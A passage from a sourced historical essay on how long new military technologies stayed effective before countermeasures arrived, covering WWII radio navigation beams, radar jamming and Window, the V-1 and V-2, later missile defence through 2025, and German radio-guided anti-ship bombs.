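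Knickebein ("crooked leg") was a much more powerful version for bombers. The pilot flew along the steady note from one transmitter until he heard the steady note from a second, whose beam crossed the first at the bomb-release point. Alfred Price, a former RAF officer and writer on electronic warfare, reports in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's journal that the aerial was 315 feet across and turned on a circular railway track, so its operators could aim it at any city in range. He gives the width of the steady-note lane as 0.3 degrees, or about 0.8 miles at a distance of 150 miles.

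Knickebein's radio waves bent slightly with the curve of the earth, and an aircraft at 20,000 feet could receive them up to 250 miles away. Engineers had expected the waves to travel in straight lines and pass too high over distant targets. German bombers already carried Lorenz receivers for landing, so most crews could use Knickebein with little extra training.

### Discovering and jamming Knickebein

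Britain had almost a year's warning of the Germans' radio navigation system. Late in 1939 the Germans tried it over Britain with a few aircraft, and in October they lost one over Scotland. Stillion and Clark report that British investigators noticed its unusually sensitive landing receiver. Today I Found Out's *Battle of the Beams* (2024) describes how an interrogator later persuaded a captured navigator to explain that Knickebein was a navigation system whose beam was less than a kilometre wide over the target.

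This evidence went to R. V. Jones, a physicist in Air Ministry intelligence. His book *Most Secret War* (1978) describes his task as anticipating how Germany would apply science to warfare, so that Britain could counter new weapons before the Germans used them. In June 1940 officials almost cancelled a flight to search for the beams because a leading radio expert now doubted that they could reach Britain. According to the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, Jones threatened to tell the prime minister who had countermanded his orders. The flight went ahead and found beams from Cleves and Bredstedt, in Germany.

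Winston Churchill, the prime minister, had a team formed to counter the beams, and it fielded its first jammers 59 days later, on 20 August. These were diathermy sets, which surgeons used to cauterise wounds, altered to transmit radio noise. The Germans first used Knickebein on a large scale on 28 August, so the first countermeasure came eight days before the first effective use. On 7 September the team began deploying a purpose-built jammer, Aspirin, which transmitted Morse dashes on the German frequencies, so that a pilot who had reached the steady-note lane would still hear dashes.

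Stillion and Clark judge Knickebein effectively useless over Britain by mid-November, after 80 days. Their account condenses a book Price wrote in the 1970s, and Price has since changed his mind about how the jamming worked. In a 2002 talk, he said German crews had told him they could usually hear the beams through it. This is plausible, because Aspirin spread its 500 watts in all directions while Knickebein concentrated the same power into narrow beams. Price now thinks crews stopped flying along the beams because the jamming showed that the British knew where the beams were, and the crews feared night fighters would be waiting. The RAF had tried this a few times without success. Price also rejects the popular story that the British deliberately bent the beams to send bombers astray.

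If Price is right, 80 days is still a reasonable length for the vulnerability window, but the window closed more because of fear than because of radio noise. The closing date also fits *The Night Offensive Against British Industry and Communications*, which reports that by November German air force leaders knew the British could interfere with Knickebein and preferred moonlit nights for their largest raids.

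### X-Gerät and the raid on Coventry

X-Gerät ("X-device") worked at higher frequencies, which made its beams more precise, and it measured the bomber's speed over the ground. The crew flew along a main beam that three other beams crossed. The first crossing warned them that they were near the target. At the second, the navigator pressed a button to start a clock, and at the third he pressed it again, which stopped one hand and started another. The new hand moved twice as fast because the second and third beams were twice as far apart as the third beam was from the target. When it caught up with the stopped hand, it closed an electrical contact and the bombs dropped.

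An aircraft that took two minutes to fly between the beams would therefore release its bombs one minute after crossing the last one. If the crew had estimated their speed instead and been wrong by 20 mph, the bombs would have missed the target by a third of a mile.

X-Gerät needed special receivers and training, so only one unit, Kampfgruppe 100, used it. From mid-November 1940 the unit flew ahead of other bombers as a pathfinder and started fires for them to aim at. The British had already learned of the system from its early trials, from equipment in crashed aircraft and from prisoners. In August 1940, a suspiciously accurate night raid on a Spitfire factory helped them find the transmissions, and they converted army radar sets into jammers called Bromide.

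The codebreakers also read some of the orders to the German transmitters. According to the website Ghost Bombers, they knew by 10 November that the stations had settings for Wolverhampton, Birmingham and Coventry. But they were too slow to give clear warning of which city would be next.

On the night of 14 November, 449 bombers attacked Coventry. A Bromide jammer under their route had no effect because it transmitted a tone of 1,500 cycles per second, the frequency used by Knickebein. X-Gerät used 2,000, and a filter in the German receivers removed the false signal. The British had recovered an X-Gerät set from a bomber that crashed on the Dorset coast eight days earlier, but they did not discover the filter until after the raid, when they corrected the jammers.

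### Did jamming save Birmingham?

Stillion and Clark write that the corrected jammers first succeeded on 19 November, when they "foiled" a similar attack on Birmingham. The table compares the two raids. The Coventry figures come from the official history, and the Birmingham figures come from two local history pages by FBEC, *19th November 1940 saw heavy bombing in Birmingham* and *Air raid November 11th 1940*. Despite its title, the second page gives German figures for the raid of the 19th.

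| | Coventry, 14 November | Birmingham, 19 November |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers sent | 509 | 439 |
| Bombers that reached the target area | 449 (88%) | 356 (81%) |
| High explosive dropped | about 500 tons | about 400 tonnes |
| People killed | 554 | 450 |
| People seriously injured | 865 | 540 |

British defenders failed to foil the raid on Birmingham, which killed 450 people. Wing Commander Edward Addison, who commanded the British jamming unit, reported that the leading aircraft had started a very large fire. The factories they damaged included the Birmingham Small Arms works, where 53 employees died and rifle production reportedly stopped for three months.

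R. V. Jones's intelligence section had a higher opinion of the jamming, and the website Ghost Bombers notes that the section was able to interpret events as proof that the countermeasures worked. Ghost Bombers also checked Jones's memoir against wartime files and found it highly reliable. But Jones could accurately report what British intelligence believed without knowing what German crews heard in their headphones.

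At a reunion of Kampfgruppe 100, Price asked half a dozen former radio operators about British jamming of X-Gerät, and none could remember hearing any. The officer who had set up the beams explained that his stations would turn on decoy beams early and switch on the real ones only a few minutes before the bombers arrived. Decades-old memories are weak evidence, but Price then went through the unit's raid reports. He found only four cases of effective jamming, none of them in November 1940: one in December 1940, one in March 1941 and two in May 1941.

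Later raids were less concentrated than the one on Coventry, which Price attributes to the conditions at Coventry rather than to jamming. The city had a full moon, a clear sky, many timber-framed buildings and few guns. According to the official history too, the crews scarcely needed the beams that night. Decoy fires also drew bombs away from some targets. The British lit 17 in March 1941, and 16 had some success.

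The date by which Britain had countered X-Gerät therefore depends on which source one accepts. Stillion and Clark say that jammers covered all of southern England by mid-January 1941, two months after Coventry. Price's evidence suggests that jamming had still not made the system useless when the heavy raids ended in May, which would mean Britain was vulnerable for at least six months. An official despatch in The Gazette supports Price, at least for the first weeks, by calling the Germans' ability to find their targets in wintry weather "disturbing".

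Jamming seems to have worked better in April 1942, when the Germans brought X-Gerät back with a tone too high to hear. The British had about six weeks' warning and had adapted their jammers, but before using them they waited for listening stations to confirm the new tone. A design fault kept the stations from detecting it. After the British corrected the fault and began jamming, the share of bombs on target fell from about 50 percent to 13 percent.

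### Y-Gerät

The third system, Y-Gerät, measured the bomber's distance from a single ground station. The station transmitted a signal, equipment on the aircraft sent it straight back, and the delay gave the range. A direction finder gave the bearing. A German controller could then steer the aircraft by radio and tell the crew when to drop their bombs.

The British picked up the aircraft's reply and rebroadcast it from the BBC's idle television transmitter in north London. The extra signal altered the apparent delay, and an error of ten millionths of a second would make the aircraft appear almost a mile from its true position. The British began at low power so that the Germans would blame their own equipment, then increased the power over several nights.

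In February and March 1941, small numbers of bombers used Y-Gerät against aircraft factories and other small targets. According to the official history, the usual result was a spectacular near miss, and technical difficulties hindered the countermeasures. Some of the misses may therefore have been due to the system's own errors. If Y-Gerät could do no better than near misses, it never achieved a militarily significant result and opened no vulnerability window.

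### The Kammhuber Line and the bomber stream

British bombers over Germany faced a growing chain of radar stations that eventually ran from Denmark to the Swiss border. The British named it the Kammhuber Line after the general who built it. Each station controlled a "box" about 10 nautical miles wide and 17 deep, with a night fighter circling inside.

A long-range Freya radar detected an approaching bomber. When the bomber was about 30 miles away, a more accurate radar, the Würzburg, took over and measured the bomber's height as well as its position, while a second Würzburg tracked the fighter. Operators projected both positions onto a frosted glass table. The controller guided the fighter to within about three miles of the bomber, close enough for the fighter's own radar to detect it.

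A box could complete about six interceptions an hour. This was usually enough, because British crews chose their own routes and reached the target over a period of up to seven hours. As the line came into use, Bomber Command's losses rose from about 2 percent of sorties in late 1941 to over 4 percent in early 1942.

The British responded with the bomber stream, in which crews used GEE to keep to a common route and timetable. Suppose each box can intercept six bombers an hour. If 200 bombers cross ten boxes over five hours, each box meets four an hour and has time to intercept them all. If the same 200 pass through one box in an hour, it can intercept only six. The stream saturated the defences in this way without any new weapon. Bomber Command first used the full method on 30 May 1942, when it sent about a thousand bombers to Cologne.

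The Germans built more boxes, several deep in places, and directed extra fighters into the stream. By mid-1943 losses averaged about 5 percent, according to Jack Furner, a wartime bomber navigator who also spoke at the 2002 seminar.

### Window over Hamburg

The British first used Window, strips of metallised paper that reflect radar pulses, on the night of 24 July 1943. Both sides had held it back for more than a year. A strip reflects most strongly when it is half as long as the radar's wavelength. The German Würzburg radar worked at around 500 million cycles per second, a wavelength of about 60 centimetres, so the British cut the strips to 30 centimetres.

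A bundle of some 2,000 strips looked like a heavy bomber on a radar screen, and the echo lasted about 15 minutes. More than 740 bombers attacked Hamburg that night, and each crew dropped one bundle a minute, so there could be about 11,100 false echoes at any moment, 15 for every bomber. The false echoes were stationary or slow, but there were too many for operators to pick out the bombers. The fighters' own radar used a similar wavelength and failed too. Searchlights moved aimlessly, and the guns fired without aiming at particular aircraft.

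The first raid lost 12 bombers, or 1.5 percent of the force, a quarter of the loss rate in earlier attacks on Hamburg. In the second raid, on 27 July, concentrated bombing in hot, dry weather started a firestorm that killed over 30,000 people.

The Germans recovered by changing how they used their fighters. Hajo Herrmann, a former bomber pilot, had already formed a small unit to try a method called *Wilde Sau* ("wild boar"). Pilots flew single-seat day fighters to the city under attack and looked for bombers outlined against the fires below. They needed to know only where the bomber stream was going, which the clouds of Window made obvious. Herrmann's unit had some success in the last of the Hamburg raids.

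In the other method, *Zahme Sau* ("tame boar"), controllers broadcast a running commentary on the bomber stream's position and sent radar-equipped fighters into it. Once inside, a crew could tell bombers from foil by speed, because their fighter closed quickly on the drifting foil but slowly on a bomber flying the same way.

British losses rose from 12 aircraft in the first Hamburg raid to 17 in the second and 27 in the third. On 23 August, 30 days after the first use of Window, the Germans shot down 56 of 727 bombers sent to Berlin, or 7.7 percent. Fighters shot down at least 33 of these, and *Wilde Sau* pilots shot down 20 or more. Berlin was a longer flight than Hamburg, so the losses are not strictly comparable, but Window clearly no longer protected the bombers well enough. The Germans recovered this quickly partly because Herrmann had begun work before Window appeared, and partly because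 the new methods needed little new equipment. Window still confused the Würzburgs, and the British kept dropping it until the end of the war.

The new German tactics depended on radio instructions, so the British set out to disrupt them. By late October, German-speaking controllers in England were broadcasting false orders to the night fighters. The Germans responded with stronger transmitters. In 1944 the British introduced Jostle, a 2.5-kilowatt jammer that modified American B-17s carried above the bomber stream.

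Between late 1943 and mid-1944, a crew's chance of surviving 30 missions rose from about 20 percent to about 80 percent, which implies that the loss rate per mission fell from about 5.2 percent to 0.7 percent. Stillion and Clark credit the improvement largely to electronic warfare, although shorter flights to targets in France before the Normandy landings probably also helped.

Protecting the bombers diverted other aircraft from bombing, an effect known as virtual attrition. Stillion and Clark count about 250 modified bombers supporting 1,000 others, and conclude that German defences kept a fifth of the force from dropping bombs. Furner, who flew with the support group, gives its planned strength as about 100 support aircraft plus four squadrons of Mosquito night fighters. The share diverted from bombing would be nearer a tenth by his figures.

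### H2S and the pace of countermeasures

Stillion and Clark report that average countermeasure times fell from almost three months to about 45 days. The British radars built around the cavity magnetron were the one exception.

In a magnetron, a heated cathode gives off electrons inside a block of copper. A strong magnet bends their path, and they generate powerful radio waves of very short wavelength as they sweep past cavities in the copper. The University of Edinburgh (2024) dates an early industrial prototype, which produced 500 watts, to May 1940. Engineers raised the output to 25 kilowatts within months. German industry could build receivers for such short waves but not powerful transmitters.

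The RAF used the magnetron in H2S, a bomber radar that scanned the ground. Water reflected the pulses away from the aircraft and looked dark on the screen, while buildings returned strong echoes and looked bright, so a coastal city stood out. H2S needed no ground station, so it worked at any distance from Britain.

Bomber Command first used its H2S ground-mapping radar on 30 January 1943. Three days later a night fighter shot down one of the aircraft carrying it, and German technicians found the set during a routine search of the wreck. A British raid destroyed that set on 1 March, but by late March the Germans had assembled a working one from other wrecks and knew what it was for. They did not field their own radar in the same band until April 1945, 25 months after that. British engineers had predicted a delay of about two years. The Germans took less than two months to understand the captured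 device, so nearly all of the delay came from learning to manufacture it.

The Germans took these 25 months to copy the technology, which is harder than countering it. Their first countermeasure was a receiver that detected H2S transmissions and guided fighters towards the bombers sending them. The receiver began to reach combat units in September 1943, just over seven months after the radar's introduction. Stillion and Clark also say that the Germans could not jam H2S, but the Royal Air Force Historical Society's glossary lists a German ground jammer for it, Postklystron, without giving a date.

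The table gives the interval for the best-dated systems, from first large-scale or operational use to first countermeasure.

| System | First use | First countermeasure | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knickebein | 28 August 1940 | Diathermy jammers, 20 August 1940 | 8 days before first use |
| X-Gerät | 14 November 1940 | Corrected jammers, 19 November (Stillion and Clark) or December 1940 (Price) | 5 days, or 17 to 47 days |
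| GEE | 8 March 1942 | Jamming, 4 August 1942 | 149 days |
| H2S | 30 January 1943 | Homing receivers, September 1943 | Over 7 months |
| Window | 24 July 1943 | *Wilde Sau*, last Hamburg raid | 5 to 9 days |

These five intervals do not shrink steadily. Britain responded quickly in 1940 because it had learned about both German systems from their trials. Germany was slow to counter GEE and H2S, partly because the British had protected GEE from early discovery and H2S used a component that German industry could not make. The average interval could still have fallen across a larger set of devices, but it is a poor guide to how long any one device would stay useful.

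## The V-1, the V-2 and the long search for missile defence

By 1944 Germany had too few bombers and trained crews to attack London in force, so it turned to two weapons that flew without a crew. The V-1, or flying bomb, was a small jet-powered aircraft. The V-2 was the first long-range ballistic missile, a rocket whose engine burns only at the start of the flight and which then coasts in an arc to its target. Each carried a warhead of about a ton. Within eleven weeks of the first heavy attack, British defenders were bringing down most of the V-1s, but they had no way to stop a V-2 in flight.

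### The two weapons compared

Most of the figures below come from a despatch in The Gazette by Air Marshal Roderick Hill, who commanded Britain's air defences during both campaigns. The V-2's average speed is its range of about 200 miles divided by its flight time. The figure for its peak height is a quarter of that range, which is the height a projectile launched for maximum distance would reach without air resistance.

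| | V-1 | V-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 340 mph at the English coast, 400 mph over London | At least 2,400 mph on average |
| Height | 2,000 to 3,000 feet | About 50 miles at its peak |
| Flight time to London | About 25 minutes from northern France | Under 5 minutes from The Hague |
| Warning | Up to 6 minutes before it reached the coast | A minute or two, if all the equipment worked |

The fastest British fighters could just catch a V-1. Gunners on the coast could eventually fire at it for the 90 seconds it took to cross a strip about eight and a half miles deep. Because it flew straight and level, it was also their first target of the war that could not dodge.

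A V-2 fell through the last 30,000 feet, roughly the reach of a heavy anti-aircraft gun, in about ten seconds. A shell needed much of that time to climb, so gunners would have had to fire before the rocket came within reach, aiming at a point they had predicted from imprecise radar tracks.

### What Britain had ready

Britain had begun preparing for the V-1 more than six months before the first one arrived. In December 1943 Allied bombers began attacking its launch sites in France, which the British called "ski sites" after their long curved storage buildings. By the end of April 1944 most were unusable. The bombing was one reason the Germans missed their goal of opening fire before the end of 1943. But they were already building simpler sites that were harder to see, and by 12 June the British had found 66 of these and bombed almost none.

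Hill and General Frederick Pile, who commanded the anti-aircraft guns, had a defence plan ready by March. Existing radar stations could detect the V-1, and volunteer observers had learned to recognise it. The planners expected a month's warning and allowed up to 25 days to move the guns and balloons into place. They received no warning, but moved most of them into place in five days.

The planners had made two wrong assumptions. The Air Ministry expected the V-1 to fly at 6,000 or 7,000 feet. It flew lower, at a height that was still beyond the reach of light guns but where it crossed the sky too fast for the crews of heavy mobile guns, who turned them by hand. (*The Defense of Antwerp Against the V-1 Missile* (1971), a US Army officer's thesis, puts most of the V-1s sent against England at 4,000 to 5,000 feet. Hill's lower figure is more credible because he flew against them himself.) The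 planners also expected German jamming, so they put the guns in hollows on the North Downs, the hills south of London, to shield their radar. Allied bombing had already destroyed most of the jammers.

Four V-1s reached England on 13 June 1944 and killed six people. The main attack began on the night of 15 June. In the next 24 hours the Germans launched over 200, of which 73 reached London. The window therefore opened on 15 June, because the first four bombs had no real effect on the war.

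### Radar, predictor and proximity fuze

A V-1 at the coast flew at about 500 feet a second. If a shell took ten seconds to reach it, the gunners had to aim almost a mile ahead of the bomb, and the shell had to burst at the right moment.

In late June they began to receive an American radar, the SCR-584, that followed a target automatically. Hyatt's *Fleet Air Defense* describes the method most tracking radars of the period used. The aerial swung its beam in a small circle around the target's approximate position. If the target was off centre, its echo grew stronger and weaker with each turn. The size of the change showed how far off centre the target was, and the timing showed in which direction. Motors then moved the aerial to correct the error.

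The radar sent its measurements to an electrical predictor, a computer that worked out the bomb's course and speed and calculated where it would be when a shell reached it. Power-driven guns then turned to the right angle without a man having to wind a handle.

The remaining problem was timing the burst. Crews had previously set a clockwork fuze on each shell before firing, and an error of a tenth of a second made a shell travelling at 2,000 feet a second burst 200 feet from the intended place. The proximity fuze, a tiny radio in the nose of the shell, removed the need to set a time. It sent out radio waves and set off the explosive when the reflection from a target became strong enough.

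None of this equipment was developed in response to the V-1. American engineers were already working on the proximity fuze in April 1942, when, according to Hyatt, the physicist Merle Tuve sketched an organisation chart that included the task of protecting it from jamming. Most of the design and production was complete before the window opened, so the defenders mainly had to deploy the equipment and train its crews.

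### Moving the guns to the coast

In the first month, up to 13 July, fighters destroyed 883 of the 1,192 V-1s that the defences brought down. Ground crews removed the fighters' armour and paint and polished their surfaces, which, along with more powerful fuel, made them up to 30 mph faster. But a pilot over land had about five minutes to find a bomb and shoot it down before it reached the guns. If he fired from too close, the explosion could destroy his own aircraft.

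Pilots and gunners also got in each other's way. Fighters chased flying bombs into the gun belt, and gunners fired at fighters by mistake. Hill decided to keep fighters out of the belt altogether. One of his staff, Air Commodore G. H. Ambler, was writing to explain the new rule to the pilots when he concluded that the belt was in the wrong place.

On the coast, the gunners would see their targets better and their radar would pick up fewer echoes from the ground. Most of the bombs they hit would fall into the sea. The gunners could also use shells with proximity fuzes, which were too dangerous to fire over inhabited land. But the gun belt would split the area where fighters could chase the bombs.

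Hill heard the proposal on the morning of 13 July and ordered the move that evening without asking the Air Ministry, which later reprimanded him. By dawn on 17 July the heavy guns were in action on the coast, and 23,000 men and women had moved with their equipment.

In the first week after the move, the defences destroyed a smaller share of the bombs than in the week before. The guns did better, which encouraged Hill, but not enough to offset the decline he had expected in the fighters' results. In the second week, little more than a quarter of the bombs reached London. In the third, bad weather hampered the fighters, and the guns destroyed a larger share than the fighters for the first time over a full week. According to a wartime government announcement, the guns shot down 17 percent of the bombs that entered their belt in the first week after the move and 74 percent in the last week of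 the main attack.

| Period | Bombs the defences observed | Brought down | Reached London |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June to 15 July 1944 | 2,934 | 42% | 43% |
| 17 to 22 July | 473 | – | 43% |
| 16 July to 5 September | 3,791 | 59% | 28% |
| 28 August alone | 97 | 93% | 4% |
| 16 September 1944 to 14 January 1945 | 638 | 63% | 10% |
| 3 to 29 March 1945 | 125 | 73% | 10% |

The table leaves out bombs that crashed soon after launch. *The Flying-Bomb Offensive*, an appendix to the British official history, puts the total launched at 10,492, of which 2,419 (23 percent) reached London.

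The guns' share of the bombs brought down rose from 21 percent in the first period to 54 percent after the move. The move and the new equipment took effect at almost the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the rise. At Antwerp, American and British gunners used the same kinds of radar and fuze, with few fighters, and destroyed over 70 percent of the V-1s that threatened the port area. This suggests that the equipment mattered a great deal wherever it was used.

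The best closing date for the window is around 28 August, which makes it 74 days long. Allied troops captured the launch areas a few days later, so the Germans never tested the finished defence with a long attack from France. They did get round it on 24 December, when about 50 bombers launched V-1s towards Manchester from over the North Sea, where there was no gun belt. All 30 V-1s that came within range of the reporting system crossed the coast, although only one hit the city.

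### The V-2 offensive

British experts at first thought the rocket weighed 70 or 80 tons and carried a ten-ton warhead. *The Long-Range Rocket*, a chapter of the same official history, recounts how Polish agents collected fragments from German trials and how a stray test rocket landed in Sweden. By late August 1944 intelligence officers knew that the V-2 weighed about 12 tons and carried a one-ton warhead. But on 6 September the Vice-Chiefs of Staff concluded that London no longer needed to expect rockets, because Allied troops were overrunning northern France. Two days later the first V-2 to hit London, launched from the Netherlands, fell on Chiswick.

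The Germans needed only a small slab of concrete or a firm stretch of road to launch a V-2. Analysts examined nearly 100,000 photographs of the western Netherlands without finding one firing point. But the Dutch resistance reported launches almost as they happened, and from November Hill's fighters bombed storage areas in and around The Hague. After a heavy attack in February 1945 the rockets almost stopped for more than 60 hours, then resumed at the same rate. On 3 March, 56 medium bombers aimed at a wood in The Hague and hit Dutch civilians instead. Hill concluded that the rate of fire depended mainly on supplies and that the attacks had little effect on it.

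British intelligence also tried to make the Germans miss. It controlled the German spies in Britain and had them report real hits in central London with the times of rockets that had fallen short, so that the Germans would think their short shots were on target. J. C. Masterman, who chaired the committee that ran these agents, later wrote that the average point of impact moved east by about two miles a week in January and February 1945. The rocket was so inaccurate that some of this drift could have been chance.

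In December 1944 Pile asked to try shooting the rockets down. Radar would give warning of a launch, and the guns would fill part of the sky with shell fragments in the rocket's path. One scientist put the chance of success at one in a hundred and another at one in a thousand. In March a panel estimated that firing 400 shells at a rocket would give, at best, a one in 30 chance of stopping it. Pile offered to triple the rate of fire, which would have raised the chance to about one in ten. At mid-February's rate of ten rockets a day, his guns would have fired 12,000 shells a day to stop about one rocket, and fragments would have fallen on the city. The Chiefs of Staff refused on 30 March, three days after the last V-2 landed.

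Ground troops did more than bombing or deception to stop the V-weapons. *Report No. 137*, a Canadian Army history, credits Canadian soldiers with clearing most of the V-1 sites in France. In September 1944 the Allied airborne landing at Arnhem led the Germans to pull their V-2 troops away from The Hague. This spared London for 15 days, far longer than any air attack did. The V-2 troops left for good in late March 1945, as the Allied advance threatened to cut them off. By then 518 rockets had hit London, and the V-2 had killed about 2,700 people in Britain.

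After 200 days of V-2 attacks, defenders still had no counter to the rocket, and the gap in defence it exposed lasted for decades. Hill considered the V-2 a harassing weapon with no clear military result, so it could be argued that it never gave the attackers a military advantage.

### Nuclear interceptors and Patriot

After the war, radar improved enough to follow a ballistic missile, but guiding an interceptor close enough to destroy it with ordinary explosive remained very difficult. American and Soviet designers made up for the inaccuracy with nuclear warheads. The Soviet Union deployed nuclear-armed interceptors around Moscow. A 1972 treaty limited both countries to very small defences. The United States completed a site in North Dakota in 1975 and shut it down within months, partly because nuclear explosions overhead could blind the system's own radars.

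These systems were designed for nuclear war and did not protect cities from conventional missiles. In 1991 Iraq fired modified Scuds, Soviet-designed descendants of the V-2, at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The United States defended both countries with Patriot, an anti-aircraft missile it had adapted for missile defence. Like a shell with a proximity fuze, Patriot exploded near its target and sprayed it with fragments.

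The US Army first said Patriot had stopped about 80 percent of the Scuds it engaged over Saudi Arabia and 50 percent over Israel, then lowered these figures to 70 and 40 percent. In 1992 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 percent of engagements. Theodore Postol and George Lewis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied news videos and found almost no clear successes.

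Defenders of Patriot objected that ordinary video could miss the moment of interception, because a Scud falling at a mile a second moves more than 50 metres between frames. That is a fair criticism of measuring miss distances from video, but it does not explain the warheads that exploded on the ground after an apparent hit. The Iraqi missiles also tended to break up as they fell, which presented Patriot with several possible targets. A Patriot fragment that hit the empty fuel tank could look like a success and leave the warhead intact. The Army's figures were almost certainly too high, but the true success rate is unknown.

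One well-understood failure of missile defence came on 25 February 1991, when a Scud killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia. The Patriot computer there had been running for about 100 hours, and a rounding error had put its clock out by a third of a second. A Scud moves more than 500 metres in that time, so the radar searched for it in the wrong part of the sky.

### Hit-to-kill and the recent record

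Newer interceptors destroy a missile by colliding with it, a method called hit-to-kill. At a closing speed of three kilometres a second, each kilogram of interceptor strikes with about as much energy as a kilogram of TNT releases. A direct hit is therefore much more likely than a spray of fragments to destroy the warhead, but the interceptor has to steer itself to within centimetres in the last moments.

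The hit-to-kill version of Patriot reached the field nearly six decades after the V-2 and about ten years after the Scud attacks of 1991. Norsk Luftvern's *The Offence Sets the Agenda*, an AI-assisted article on a Norwegian air defence blog, counts from the Scud attacks and treats ten years as the usual delay between a new threat and its answer. That figure is right only if the threat was new in 1991.

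Since then, defenders have intercepted ballistic missiles in much larger numbers. Iran fired more than 100 at Israel in April 2024, and only a few hit anything, although American officials thought about half had failed on their own. In October 2024 it fired 180 to 200, and analysts counted more than 30 impacts at one Israeli air base. In June 2025 it fired about 550 over twelve days, and Israeli officials put the interception rate at about 86 percent. Armed forces have reason to exaggerate such figures, and Israel does not try to stop missiles heading for open ground. Even so, nobody could plausibly have made such a claim in 1991.

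Ukraine has had less success. In 2023 it used a Patriot system to shoot down a Kinzhal, a fast Russian missile launched from aircraft. But in October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles had fallen from 37 percent in August to 6 percent in September, after Russia changed how its missiles manoeuvred in their final dive. The figures cover only two months and include the whole country, much of which has no Patriot battery nearby. Still, so sharp a fall suggests that an attacker can partly overcome an existing defence by altering its missiles.

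### Do decoys defeat the defence?

Above the atmosphere, there is no air to slow a light object more than a heavy one, so a balloon travels alongside a warhead. Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues (2000) argued in *Countermeasures* that any country able to build a long-range missile could therefore defeat the defence the United States was then planning. The attacker could put its nuclear warhead inside a metal-coated balloon and release it with many empty ones. The defenders could not pick out the warhead by its appearance, because every object would look like a balloon. Even if ten interceptors each destroyed one of 20 balloons, the warhead would have an even chance of getting through.

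An attacker could also surround the warhead with a shroud cooled by liquid nitrogen. The American interceptors find their targets by heat, and a shroud that cold would give off about one two-hundredth as much heat radiation as one at room temperature. An attacker using chemical or biological weapons could divide the payload into many small bomblets soon after launch. Postol and Lewis, the critics of Patriot, were among the eleven physicists and engineers who made this case.

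CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* argues that decoys and other penetration aids have proved much harder to build than they sound. By 1978 the United States had spent $1.9 billion on one programme for warheads and decoys. An early set of penetration aids for its submarine missiles would have failed against the Moscow defences, because the jammers worked on the wrong frequencies and the decoys were too small for Soviet radar to see. In 1969 the US Air Force concluded that the safest way through a good defence was to send only real warheads. An attacker also cannot easily find out whether the defender has updated its software to recognise the decoys.

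CSIS adds that American-built defences have intercepted Russian missiles carrying countermeasures in Ukraine. This is good evidence that decoys do not always work, but weak evidence about balloons in space. Russia's short-range missiles spend much or all of their flight within the atmosphere, where air resistance soon separates a balloon from a warhead. Iran's longer-range missiles do leave the atmosphere, but nobody has shown that they carried balloons like those in the argument. The history of American difficulties with decoys is a stronger reply, because it makes it doubtful that a new missile power could trust its own. However, a government that only wanted to cast doubt on the defence might not need decoys it could trust.

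### Short-range and intercontinental missiles

Modern interceptors can now defend against short-range missiles with conventional warheads, but only in places that have enough interceptors to last (a later section covers their price and supply). Other places, including most of Ukraine, remain vulnerable. A Patriot battery can protect a city or an air base from ballistic missiles, but not a whole country, so even a rich defender has to choose what to cover.

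Intercontinental missile warheads arrive at more than four miles a second, several times as fast as a Scud. A defence that covers a whole continent has to hit them in space, where lightweight decoys work best. No country has used an intercontinental missile in war, so a window cannot be dated from first effective use, but countries have been exposed to these missiles since the late 1950s.

The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to stop long-range missiles, and they have hit their targets in a little over half of their tests. If each had a 55 percent chance of success and their failures were unrelated, four fired at one warhead would stop it 96 percent of the time, and 44 would be enough for 11 warheads. But a decoy that fooled one interceptor would probably fool the other three as well. Even if failures were unrelated, the system could handle only a small attack, such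 as one from North Korea, and not a full attack from Russia, which has more than a thousand warheads on long-range missiles.

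## Anti-ship missiles and the defence of warships, 1943 to the present

German guided weapons began sinking ships almost ten months before the first V-1 reached England. Unlike the V-1 and V-2, they depended on a radio link to the aircraft that launched them, and the Allies learned to jam it within months. Later missiles steered themselves. Israel had a working defence against these within six years of the first sinking by one, but the US Navy took about thirteen years to install its first automatic gun designed to stop them.

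### The radio-guided weapons of 1943

The Hs 293 was a small glider with a warhead and a rocket that burned for about twelve seconds. A bomber released it several miles from the target. The Fritz X was an armour-piercing bomb of over 3,000 pounds with steerable fins, dropped from about 18,000 feet. A crewman in the bomber steered either weapon by radio until it hit, watching a flare or light in its tail. Cox (2018) notes in *Fritz X* that a bomber guiding a Fritz X had to fly straight and level, which exposed it to fighters.

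Monash University's *Henschel Hs 293* dates the first successful guided-missile attack to 27 August 1943, when an Hs 293 sank the British sloop Egret. Egret was carrying equipment to identify the Germans' control frequencies. On 9 September, two Fritz X bombs hit the Italian battleship Roma as it sailed to join the Allies, killing 1,393 men by Cox's count. C.I.C. (1945), a US Navy magazine, reports an estimate from the weeks around the Allied landings at Salerno, Italy, that nearly half the guided bombs launched had hit or caused damaging near misses.

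A German physicist's letter to the British in November 1939 had hinted at such weapons, but Naval Gazing's *German Guided Bombs Part 4* says they disregarded it as too good to be true. The first jammers were at sea by the end of September 1943, but they covered frequencies only up to 35 megahertz, and the Germans were using 48 to 50. C.I.C. says the early jamming seemed to improve morale without affecting the missiles.

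Two American destroyer escorts, the Frederick C. Davis and the Herbert C. Jones, then sailed with Mediterranean convoys to find the right frequency. On 6 November they picked up signals between 48 and 50 megahertz just as lookouts saw missiles being launched. During another attack on 26 November they jammed many of the signals, and the Jones delayed jamming long enough to record one. That day an Hs 293 sank the troopship Rohna, killing more than 1,100 people.

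The recording contained two tones that alternated about ten times a second. If one tone lasted 80 thousandths of a second and the other 20, the missile turned one way, and the opposite proportions turned it the other way. A jammer that imitated the tones could therefore send the missile off course. But the operator first had to find which of about twenty channels the Germans were using, and he trained to do so within 15 seconds because most flights lasted less than a minute. British engineers avoided the search by transmitting two signals 3 megahertz apart. The missile's receiver converted every channel to an internal frequency of 3 megahertz, and the two signals combined inside it at that frequency to drown out the command.

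Crews reported great success with the early jammers, but Lutz doubted these reports in *General Instructions for Guided Missile Countermeasure Systems* (1944). So many Hs 293s were defective that a crew could easily see one fall out of control and credit the jammer. Better evidence comes from the spring of 1944, when the navy began assigning ships with powerful jammers to all important Mediterranean convoys. According to C.I.C., guided bombs hit no ship in those convoys.

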